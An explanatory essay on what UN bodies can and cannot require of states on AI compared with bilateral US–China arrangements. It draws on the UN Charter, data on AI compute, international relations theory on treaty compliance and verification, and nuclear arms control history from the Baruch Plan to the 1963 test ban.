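# Limits of UN regulation of AI compared with bilateral US–China arrangements

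## What the UN can require of states, and why two states matter most in AI

The United Nations (UN), founded in 1945, is an organisation of 193 states that exists to keep the peace and give governments a permanent forum for working on common problems. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of those problems, and UN bodies now discuss both the systems that companies train and how armed forces use them. The United States and China lead the field and have begun to discuss AI directly with each other, outside the UN. Whether UN bodies can constrain AI depends partly on what the UN can legally order its members to do and partly on who has the technology.

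A multilateral arrangement is open to many states, which in UN bodies usually means all 193 member states, while a bilateral arrangement is between two.

### What UN bodies may decide

The Charter of the United Nations, the treaty that every member accepts on joining, divides the UN's work among several bodies, two of which matter most here. Every member has a seat and one vote in the General Assembly, which may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter but can do little more than recommend. On weapons, Article 11 allows it to consider "the principles governing disarmament and the regulation of armaments" and make recommendations about them. Recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, while most other questions need a simple majority. States have no legal duty to follow such recommendations, even if they voted for them.

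The Assembly does bind members on the UN's internal administration. It sets the budget and each member's share of it, and a member whose arrears reach two years' contributions normally loses its vote. It can also set up new bodies, such as the scientific panel on AI it created in 2025, but none of these powers lets it regulate what happens inside data centres.

The Security Council can give orders to states. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, all UN members "agree to accept and carry out" the Council's decisions, including members that voted against a decision or were not on the Council. A decision can bind states without citing Article 25, and the Council has seldom cited it explicitly. An official UN record of practice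 lists four resolutions that did so between 1985 and 1999, three of which stressed Iraq's duty to comply.

On paper, the Security Council could order a limit on AI. It would first have to determine, under Article 39, that some development in AI is a threat to the peace, and could then order measures under Article 41, such as cutting economic relations with a state. Enforcement measures of this kind are exempt from the Charter's ban on UN intervention in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". The ban would otherwise seem to cover a company training a model in its home country. The Council has a precedent for giving orders to every state at once in its resolution 1540 of 2004, which required all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups.

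Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a substantive decision. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and under Article 27 of the UN Charter these must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, but its vote against does. A permanent member must abstain when it is party to a dispute that the Council is trying to settle peacefully, but this rule does not cover enforcement, so it can veto measures against itself. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, so neither the United States nor China could alone keep AI off the Council's agenda if nine members wanted to discuss it.

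### Treaties, consensus and promises

Even the drafters of the UN Charter expected arms limits to come mostly by consent. Article 26 makes the Security Council responsible for drawing up plans for regulating armaments, but the plans then go to the member states. States usually take on new legal duties of this kind by treaty, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. After signing, a government normally also has to ratify the text, which means confirming it through its own constitutional process. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so a president can sign a text that never takes effect for the country.

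Before states can ratify a treaty, they have to agree on its text. Many UN negotiations work by consensus, which means a text passes only if no participating state objects. Consensus requires less than unanimous support, since a state that dislikes the text can let it pass by staying silent. But it also gives every participant something close to a veto, which the Charter reserves for the Security Council's five permanent members. The General Assembly often prefers consensus too. It adopted the outcome of a twenty-year review of its information society summits that way in December 2025, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). If a state objects, though, the Assembly can still hold a vote. A body with a strict consensus rule, such as the one in which states have discussed autonomous weapons, cannot resolve an objection by voting,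 so one determined government can hold up a text for years.

Negotiators tolerate the consensus rule because a majority can outvote a major military power but cannot make it join the treaty afterwards. Under the rule, such a power can block agreement during negotiations, when the others can still change the text to meet its objections. The result is often a weak text or no text at all.

A treaty in force creates legal duties for the states that accept it. A political commitment is a public promise between governments that creates no legal duty. Governments often prefer political commitments because they need no ratification, can start at once, and can be abandoned without breaking the law. The Pax Silica declaration of December 2025 is a political commitment. It founded a US-led group that aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues counted 24 signatories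 after the group's summit in June 2026.

Whether an agreement is legally binding does not depend on how many states join it. For example, two states can sign a binding treaty, and all 193 UN member states can adopt a non-binding declaration.

### What counts as constraint

Legal force is also different from practical effect. To constrain a state or a company is to make it act differently than it otherwise would have, including by not doing something it had planned. A binding treaty against a weapon that nobody wants constrains no one, while an informal understanding that leads an army to cancel a programme does constrain. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement, so the evidence has to be indirect: plans that a government dropped, money it gave up, or conduct that changed after the agreement and has no better explanation.

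UN bodies also do useful work that does not constrain states. One example is providing information. The AI panel's 40 scientists assess the evidence under a mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and according to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because doing so would politicise the evidence. UN bodies also help states coordinate on things each already wants to do, such as reporting AI accidents in a common format. Finally, they can give agreements legitimacy. If the Assembly endorsed a deal that two states had already struck, other governments might accept it more readily as a fair rule, though the endorsement would not require the two states to do anything new.

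Any of these may lead to constraint later. A scientific report may persuade a parliament to pass a law, and a deal that others see as legitimate may last longer. But constraint begins only when someone's conduct changes, and the same standard has to apply to an informal agreement between two presidents.

UN rules on AI would normally address states, but the conduct they aim to limit is often a company's. A limit on training would reach a company only when its government turned the limit into national law or regulation. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The effect of UN rules would therefore depend largely on which governments have authority over those firms.

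### How much of AI the two states hold

Most developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are under the jurisdiction of the United States or China. Training these models takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. According to the United Nations report, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers was in the United States in 2025, 15% was in China and 10% was in the rest of the world.

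The panel took these figures from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), who searched company announcements, existing lists and news reports for large AI systems. They counted a system if, when it started up, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system, so "the 500 largest" is a generous description. The country shares rest on 470 systems that the researchers could identify as operating by March 2025, and they estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of world capacity. Coverage is also uneven, with the data including less than 4% of the AI chips that Google designs for itself and about 2% of those that Nvidia, the leading chip designer, made for sale in China.

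Pilz and colleagues still think the overall distribution is broadly representative, partly because they seem to have captured a similar fraction of American and Chinese capacity. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026), using data from Epoch AI, the research group that maintains this dataset, are more cautious and treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. The shares in the dataset also change over time. China had about 40% at the start of 2022, but the researchers could not tell whether that was a real peak or a result of sparse data.

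Newer estimates use other methods. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the chips, regardless of where they are located.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, by location, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | Pilz and colleagues |
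| AI compute since 2022, by destination, October 2026 estimate | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 of 107 | 35 of 107 | United Nations |

In every row, the two states together account for between roughly three-quarters and nine-tenths of the total. That combined share looks solid, but the gap between them is less certain. The ownership figure leaves out chips smuggled into China and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Both are substantial: Epoch AI put smuggled chips at roughly a third of all China's compute, with a wide margin of error. Totals are also a poor guide to who trains frontier models, since most AI compute probably goes to other users, as Epoch AI has pointed out. China produced more than half as many notable models as the United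 States with, on these figures, a fifth of the computing power or less. The 75 and 15 percent shares therefore probably overstate the American lead.

National shares also obscure dependence on third states. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and is based in Taiwan, which is not a UN member. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

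Compute matters less for military use. An armed force can use AI without training a frontier model, because it can start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to the United Nations report, the developers of such models cannot monitor what users do with them. Two governments could probably settle between them most of what happens in frontier training, but they could not do the same for AI on the battlefield.

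### A UN limit on training, if one capital objects

Suppose a group of states proposes a worldwide rule that nobody may train a model with more than a certain amount of compute until outside experts have checked the developer's safety measures. China is willing to accept it, but the United States objects.

The proposal could pass easily in the General Assembly, where 129 votes would be enough if all 193 members voted and the question needed a two-thirds majority. But the resolution would only be a recommendation, so American companies could go on training models as before. In the Security Council, the sponsors would need nine votes and a finding that large training runs threaten the peace, and the American veto would block the proposal. In a treaty negotiation under the consensus rule, the American delegation would object, which would prevent the adoption of a treaty.

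The sponsors would get furthest by leaving the consensus body and adopting a treaty by majority vote. The treaty could enter into force and bind China and every other state that ratified it, but it would not cover three-quarters of the computing power in the panel's figures. It is also doubtful that China would stay willing once it saw that its own companies had to stop and their American rivals did not.

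The law would work the same way if Beijing objected, because China has the same veto as the United States and the same freedom not to join. A treaty without China could cover far more of the world's compute than one without the United States. But the Senate would have to accept limits on American companies that would not apply to their main competitors, and it seems unlikely that two-thirds of senators would vote for that.

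Agreement between the United States and China would remove the largest obstacle on every route through the UN, but France, Russia or the United Kingdom could still veto a Security Council decision, and any participant could still block a consensus text. A bilateral deal would not need other states' votes.

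## What international relations research predicts about small and large agreements

The United States and China would not need other states' votes for a bilateral deal, but they would still have to agree on its terms and then keep to them. Scholars of international relations have studied both problems for decades, mostly in trade, pollution and nuclear weapons. Nearly all of them start from the fact that no authority above states can force a state to keep its word, a condition they call anarchy. They disagree about how much rules and organisations can achieve under anarchy.

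### Whether institutions change what powerful states do

Realists expect very little from international agreements. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argues that states can hurt one another, can never be sure of one another's intentions and have nobody to call for help, so each tries to be stronger than its rivals. Two worries then hinder cooperation. The first is about relative gains. A government may refuse a deal that would leave both sides better off if the deal would help its rival more. The second is cheating, which is especially dangerous in military matters because new weapons can shift the balance of power quickly.

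Realists accept that rivals make deals. Mearsheimer gives the example of Cold War arms control, which he argues was possible because the terms roughly matched the distribution of power and satisfied the superpowers' concerns about cheating. But he also holds that the strongest states shape institutions to keep or increase their own power, and that institutions have "no independent effect on state behavior". If he is right, a UN rule on AI could only record what the great powers had already decided to do.

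In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) began their reply to Mearsheimer with his past predictions. In 1990 he had written that NATO, the US-led military alliance, might disintegrate without the Soviet threat, and that the European Community would probably weaken. By 1995 both were expanding. Keohane and Martin also asked why governments would invest money and reputation in organisations that make no difference. Mearsheimer's answer was that American policymakers disliked realism and turned to a more congenial theory. Keohane and Martin found this hard to reconcile with realists' influence on policy debate.

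Institutionalists agree that states are self-interested and that power shapes institutions. But they argue that institutions also matter, because they can supply information, make promises more credible and help governments settle on one of several possible deals. Information matters for security because a government that knows little about a rival's forces has to plan for the worst.

Most of Keohane and Martin's evidence came from outside arms control. During the Falklands War of 1982, for example, Britain got its European partners to join sanctions against Argentina, partly because the European Community let it link sanctions to budget contributions. On security, they could point to NATO, whose members were allies. None of this evidence involves rivals giving up a weapon they wanted, and Keohane and Martin concede that they do not know well where institutions matter most.

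Mearsheimer's position has a different weakness, in that it is very hard to refute. He credits NATO with helping to prevent a third world war, but then says the underlying balance of power was the real cause. Anyone could explain away any institution's success in the same way.

Research on the Cold War gives the realists some support. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, since both worried that losing it would make war between them more likely. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and advantage together when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Ruggie (1995), however, points out that American officials after 1945 had institutional aims of their own for the UN, NATO and European unification, and that realists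 consistently opposed these aims, which would be odd if institutions only reflected power.

Keohane and Martin cite the political scientist Duncan Snidal, who showed that relative gains have little effect on cooperation when there are more than two states. A state with several comparable rivals falls behind the others if it turns down a good deal with one of them, but a state with a single rival doesn't run that risk, so it has less to lose by being suspicious. The United States and China are close to the two-state case in frontier AI. Including the other 191 UN members in negotiations would not change that, because hardly any of them are comparable AI powers.

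### High compliance can mean an easy promise

Some lawyers and political scientists, known as the managerial school, answer the realists by pointing out that states keep most of their agreements with little threat of punishment. They attribute most breaches to vague texts, weak administrations and changed circumstances, and they recommend help and consultation over sanctions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but reject the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They imagine a school board member who has cut her orchestras' rehearsals by 75 percent. She hears equally few mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments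 also choose which treaties to pursue, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break.

Downs and colleagues define an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth describes what the text requires, which can differ from how much it constrains states in practice. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and can punish each other's cheating by suspending the deal. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. If the cut is more than about 37 percent, even the threat of permanent punishment is not enough, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits.

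The nuclear agreements of the 1970s fit this theory well. The US–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers, and its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70 percent. The treaties at the end of the Cold War fit less well. START, for example, cut the warheads it covered by 40 percent but had no provision for punishing a violator. Downs and colleagues respond that the Soviet political system had changed so much that earlier Soviet conduct doesn't show what the country would have done without the treaties. They may be right, but if every deep agreement that holds without punishment is explained as something the parties wanted anyway, no case can count against the theory.

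Keohane and Martin cite the reduction in oil pollution from tankers as evidence that treaty rules change behaviour, while Downs and colleagues attribute it to penalties. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge, but for more than twenty years ships exceeded the limits many times over. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate ballast tanks and let ports detain any tanker without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. On either interpretation, the improvement came through a UN agency with a large membership. It probably helped that port officials can see a tank, while most discharges on the open ocean go unseen.

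Trade is another case where a large organisation acquired real penalties. Under the old world trade rules, either party to a dispute could block a ruling. Under the World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, a ruling stood unless every member wanted to reject it. Downs and colleagues doubt that states would have accepted the deeper trade commitments of that time without this change. But strong enforcement in a large body seems to last only as long as its most powerful member wants it. The United States blocked new appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which lost its quorum in December 2019.

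### When keeping a deal pays

A simple game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, shows what enforcement between two states requires. In every period, say a year, each state either complies with a deal or cheats. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 3 (R, for reward). If both cheat, each gets 1 (P, for punishment). If only one cheats, it gets 5 (T, for temptation) and the other gets less than 1. In a single round, a state does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

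Repetition can change the result, because the victim can retaliate. Suppose both states comply until one discovers the other cheating, and both cheat forever after that. Discovery takes L periods. Whether a state gains by cheating then depends on δ (delta), the weight its government gives to a payoff one period from now compared with the same payoff today. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 next period is worth 2.7 now. Leaders have a low δ if they are impatient, expect to lose office soon or doubt that the relationship will last.

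A state that always complies gets R in every period. A cheat gets T for L periods and P ever after. The first L periods carry a share of 1 − δ^L of the total weight a government gives to present and future together, and everything later carries δ^L. So complying is at least as good as cheating if

R ≥ (1 − δ^L) × T + δ^L × P,

which rearranges to

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

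If detecting cheating takes one period, δ must be at least 0.50. If it takes four periods, δ must be at least about 0.84, since 0.84⁴ is roughly 0.5. A government with a δ of 0.7 would therefore keep the deal if detection took one period but break it if detection took four, even if its goals and rival stayed the same. Permanent retaliation is the harshest response in this game, so a milder one would require more patience.

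Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition for continuous time. In his version, the delay runs until the other side responds, which may be long after it detects the violation. If cheating is detected after a year and the victim takes three more years to respond, L is 4. The US think tank NIPP (2026) argues that the United States is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. An older example is the 1920s Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warship size. Downs and colleagues cite research that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics inhibited its response to those it knew about or suspected.

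A larger gain from cheating also makes cooperation harder to sustain. If cheating alone pays 9 instead of 5, the right-hand side rises to 0.75, and the required δ becomes 0.75 for one period and about 0.93 for four. In the worst case, the cheat gains so much that the victim can no longer punish it. Fearon raises this possibility for civil wars, where a faction that takes power may destroy its opponents. A government that expected a secret training run to give it a permanent military lead would be in a similar position, and would not stay in the deal however patient it was.

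### Why patient governments may still fail to agree

The game assumes that the two states already know what complying means. Fearon's main point is that they first have to choose among many possible deals, and that each side prefers a different one. He models this as a waiting contest between two states that would both accept either of two deals. Each holds out for the deal it prefers until one gives in, and both are worse off without an agreement in the meantime.

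Patience helps governments keep a deal but makes it harder to reach one. The more a government values the future, the more it gains from lasting better terms, and the less it minds waiting another year to get them. In Fearon's numerical example, leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year and reach agreement within the first year about 63 percent of the time, with an average wait of one year. If they discounted it by only 2 percent, his formula would give an average wait of five years and about an 18 percent chance of agreement in the first. Either discount rate (a δ of about 0.90 or 0.98) is low enough to sustain compliance in the game above, even when detection takes four years, so the extra patience only delays agreement.

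These are the slowest outcomes the model allows, and many disputes would end sooner. Fearon also admits that there is no clear theoretical answer once sides can offer compromises. Even so, he expects standoffs over agreements that will bind for a long time, such as those on borders, and quicker settlements where the stakes will soon expire.

He applies the idea to the early Cold War. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, and American officials said that without them they could not prevent cheating on a disarmament agreement. But many of those officials preferred an arms race anyway, because they expected to win it. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the resulting US bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". When satellites later made it possible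 to count missiles from space, the talks that led to the 1972 agreements were mainly about which missiles to include and what levels to set.

Fearon calls this a preliminary test, and it rests on his own interpretation of one case. The record of such talks is also easy to misread, because governments rarely bargain seriously over a deal they think nobody could enforce. The talks historians can study are therefore mostly ones where cheating looked manageable, and doubts about enforcement may have stopped many others before they began.

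Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, first asks why adversaries negotiate at all. They may do so to influence an audience. Dulles supported a 1955 plan for mutual aerial inspection mainly because it would divert pressure for arms control from the public and allies while the United States kept building weapons. An American government confident of its lead in AI has the same reasons to delay an agreement while being seen to negotiate.

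### Checking compliance without helping the other side

Inspection is the obvious way to detect violations sooner. Verification, or checking whether other parties keep an agreement, can in principle be as thorough as the two sides like. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so seldom use it to escape the dilemma.

"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that arms control often fails because inspections reveal too much. In its model, one state might arm and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. A deal must be transparent enough that the monitoring state would probably catch secret arming, but the information it reveals must not give that state too great a military advantage. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its doors and defences are. If the monitoring state learns enough to win a war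 or an arms race, it has a reason to abandon the deal and use what it knows. For some weapons, no level of transparency meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three settings. Iraq obstructed international inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would exploit their access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, so the inspections never reassured anyone that its weapons programmes had ended. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on limits without them. During the Cold War, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev explained the objection to an American envoy by saying, as Fearon quotes him, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." The superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could count without the other's help.

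These three arms races account for almost 40 percent of all military build-up in the past two centuries, which makes them important cases, but the figure does not measure how much of that spending inspections could have prevented. Officials also have reasons to exaggerate their objections to monitoring. Fearon notes that the American military often used such objections as an acceptable cover for disliking the terms. Coe and Vaynman reply to such arguments that domestic opponents would have had a weaker case if thorough inspection had been safe. Both points may hold, and historians can rarely tell from an official's memo about spies which mattered more.

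The naval treaty also supports Coe and Vaynman's argument less clearly than they suggest. They treat its limits on the largest warships as the great success of the interwar years because ordinary espionage could verify them. Downs and colleagues also call the treaty path-breaking, but say it had more compliance problems than any other arms agreement. Two American carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Perhaps spies found it much harder to determine a ship's tonnage than to count ships.

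Moving verification from a rival to a UN body does not remove the conflict between openness and security. Iraq feared what the United States would learn from UN inspectors. Whether anyone can check limits on AI training without exposing the models is partly a technical question, but an international inspectorate would also have to convince the United States and China that it doesn't leak.

### Two parties or 193

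Agreements seem harder to sustain when they have more parties. If each party independently has a 2 percent chance each year of committing a breach that ends the deal, the chance that the deal survives the year is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of parties. That is about 96 percent with two parties and 2 percent with 193.

Hardly any treaty works like this example. If a state with no AI industry broke a limit on frontier training, the United States and China would have little reason to abandon the limit. The calculation should count only the states whose breach would end the deal. If there are only two such states, a treaty with 193 members is as durable as a bilateral one.

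| States whose breach would end the deal | Chance of surviving one year | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 24 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| 193 | 0.02 | practically zero |

An agreement among the Security Council's permanent members would have five parties. Pax Silica had 24 members in June 2026. It is a coalition, meaning a group of more than two states, but far fewer than the UN has, whose members choose one another. Even the two-party deal has a one in three chance of collapsing within a decade.

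Small states' breaches can still do damage indirectly. Kaplow (2014) studies agreements in which a state's willingness to comply depends on whether others do, so new information about overall compliance can change each state's decision. A few minor violations might then persuade a more important state that the agreement is failing. Because the parties would no longer be acting independently, multiplying their separate chances of complying would give the wrong answer.

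The arithmetic fits negotiation under the consensus rule better, because a single objection can block a text. If each of 193 delegations independently had a 2 percent chance of objecting, the text would pass about one time in fifty. Negotiators can improve those odds by making the agreement require less of states.

Downs and colleagues suggest another possible reason why large agreements tend to be shallow. A small group can leave out states that would often need to cheat, and then set a stricter standard and enforce it. They write "We do not know" in answer to whether states must really choose between solving a problem and including everyone.

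The Americans who designed the post-war order had a case for including all countries. Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, describes how the United States after 1945 defined multilateralism by its opposition to bilateral and discriminatory deals, which it believed gave strong states more leverage over weak ones and led to conflict. Countries had to meet conditions to join the new trade and finance organisations, but poorer and weaker states could hope to meet them. Members did not have equal influence, though. The International Monetary Fund weights votes largely by economic size, which gives the United States enough votes to block major decisions by itself.

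States can also combine multilateral and bilateral agreements. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats bilateral diplomacy as an efficient part of a multilateral system. In his account, many pairs of local rivals would prefer that neither side had nuclear weapons, but each fears that the other will build them. The superpowers could influence these rivals with threats and bribes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, offered common terms, and a state that needed more could get a separate security guarantee, usually from the United States. The "exclusion" in the title refers to the states that stayed outside.

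Verdier explains well why two great powers that already dominate the field would want a treaty open to everyone. It saves them from bargaining separately with every state that would accept the common terms. But the two powers mostly wanted to control the behaviour of others, so the argument is much less useful for judging whether the same combination can make two great powers limit themselves. Applied to AI, it suggests that the United States and China would jointly support rules against terrorist use, or against the spread of dangerous models to third states, well before they accepted any joint limit on their own developers.

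### How rules can spread without force

All of these arguments treat what governments want as given. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, develop in a three-stage life cycle. A norm first emerges when its supporters persuade some governments to adopt it. It then cascades as more states follow. Finally, states internalise it and follow it without debating it each time. Governments have different motives at each stage, so a late adopter may care mainly about its reputation, while an early one believed in the cause.

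This gives the General Assembly a role that the repeated game leaves out. Even a non-binding resolution can show how many states support a standard and make it awkward to be among the last to reject it. Finnemore and Sikkink see this as compatible with self-interest. They stress that people who promote norms often act strategically, and that governments can weigh their reputation alongside their other interests.

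A norm cascade is hard to distinguish from agreement by states that give up nothing. A hundred states may endorse a ban on a weapon that none of them could build, but that tells us very little about what they would do if they could. Norms are also likely to influence a state more slowly if it expects a large military advantage from ignoring them. The best evidence of a cascade would be a state that could build the weapon but changes its plans without expecting punishment, and whose officials cite the norm as a reason when they have nothing to gain by doing so.

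### Predictions that the cases can test

The arguments overlap, and most scholars who make one would accept parts of the others. But the arguments predict different results when states try to control a weapon or a technology. Each also needs a possible result that would count against it, because otherwise any outcome can be explained by states' power or by what they already wanted to do.

| Prediction | Drawn from | What would count against it |
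|---|---|---|
| A multilateral rule changes a great power's conduct only if that power had already decided to accept the limit. | Mearsheimer | A great power gives up something it wanted because of a rule that it had opposed. |
| A standing body that supplies information makes a deal last longer than the balance of power alone would. | Keohane and Martin | Deals with such a body collapse as quickly as deals without one when power shifts. |
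| Agreements that states keep without any threat of punishment ask little of them. | Downs and colleagues | A demanding agreement holds for years, without penalties, among states that still want the weapon. |
| Where checking is feasible, talks stall over terms, and narrow or short-lived deals come sooner. | Fearon | Both sides accept the terms, and the talks fail over fear of cheating. |
| Rivals limit what they can count from outside and avoid limits that need intrusive inspection. | Coe and Vaynman | Rivals open a capability that they depend on to each other's inspectors. |
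| Two great powers combine bilateral deals with multilateral rules mainly to restrain third states. | Verdier | They use the same combination to place equal limits on themselves. |
| States that nobody can punish change their conduct as a norm spreads. | Finnemore and Sikkink | Capable holdouts carry on unchanged, however many states adopt the norm. |

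## Nuclear weapons: from the failed UN plan of 1946 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nuclear weapons offer the longest test of these predictions, and states first tried to control them through the UN. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created the UN Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses and removing atomic bombs from national arsenals. Its members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada. Even this UN body began as a great-power bargain, since the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had agreed in Moscow a month earlier to propose it.

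### A UN authority that would own the dangerous plants

On 14 June 1946 the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). It would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. It would also control the world's uranium and thorium, and would be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives.

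Ownership by the Authority would have made inspection simpler. Inspectors would not have had to work out what each government's dangerous plants were for, because any such plant not run by the Authority would have been a violation. Baruch took this idea from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which a group of experts including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department that spring. The group believed that inspection alone could not stop a determined government.

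Baruch himself added the demand that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment of a violator. He estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. Critics thought the veto hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, including by war (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

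The order of the steps was a bigger problem. The Authority would begin with a survey of uranium deposits, which required the Soviet Union to admit foreign staff, and the United States would give up its bombs last. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned Soviet secrets in the early stages and then withdrawn with its arsenal intact.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months of ratification. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it would have disarmed without any way to check what the Soviet Union was building.

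The Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home that day, Gromyko objected that the proposals on the veto amounted to revising the Charter. The vote had no practical effect because the Commission could only report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Americans never considered running the scheme without Soviet participation. The first Soviet reactor had started up less than a week before the vote.

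In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway uses cables from Stalin's files to show that Moscow added inspection to its position in November 1946, after the Americans had criticised the lack of it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 American officials were negotiating only for propaganda, and that many expected to keep their monopoly for years. The two governments disagreed about terms, which is consistent with Fearon's model, and the Soviet Union also feared what inspectors would see, which is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's. Because each of these causes was enough to explain the plan's failure, the case cannot show which mattered more.

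In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an international commission whose inspectors would periodically visit mines and plants and investigate suspected violations. The majority rejected the proposal in 1948, based on a statement that Bertrand Goldschmidt, scientific adviser to the French delegation, had helped write. Goldschmidt later wondered whether the majority had missed a chance. In *A forerunner of the NPT?*, he points out that the proposal closely resembled the system the West adopted twenty years later. He doubts that either superpower would have given up the bomb, but thinks that more advanced talks might have led to an early treaty with only two nuclear powers, each holding few weapons. That seems optimistic, since Moscow still insisted that the ban take effect before the inspection treaty was concluded.

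### Three powers and ten days in Moscow

The first agreed limit came from a much smaller group: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. They began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in October 1958 and stopped testing while they talked. By January 1962 they had held 353 meetings in Geneva, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and the Soviet Union had resumed testing.

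The talks stalled over underground explosions, which are hard to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site. The Americans first wanted about twenty inspections a year and later came down to seven. The Soviet Union offered three, then none, then two or three. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes the memoirs of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this danger, and Khrushchev admitted it when he no longer had a negotiating reason to exaggerate.

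In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a narrower ban, which the West had proposed several times. It covered tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. With inspections no longer at issue, negotiators in Moscow finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days. The treaty was binding and open to all states.

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three powers and greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did much less to restrain weapons development. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes how President Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests. Because open-air explosions had been the most visible part of the arms race, ending them also reduced public pressure for a complete ban.

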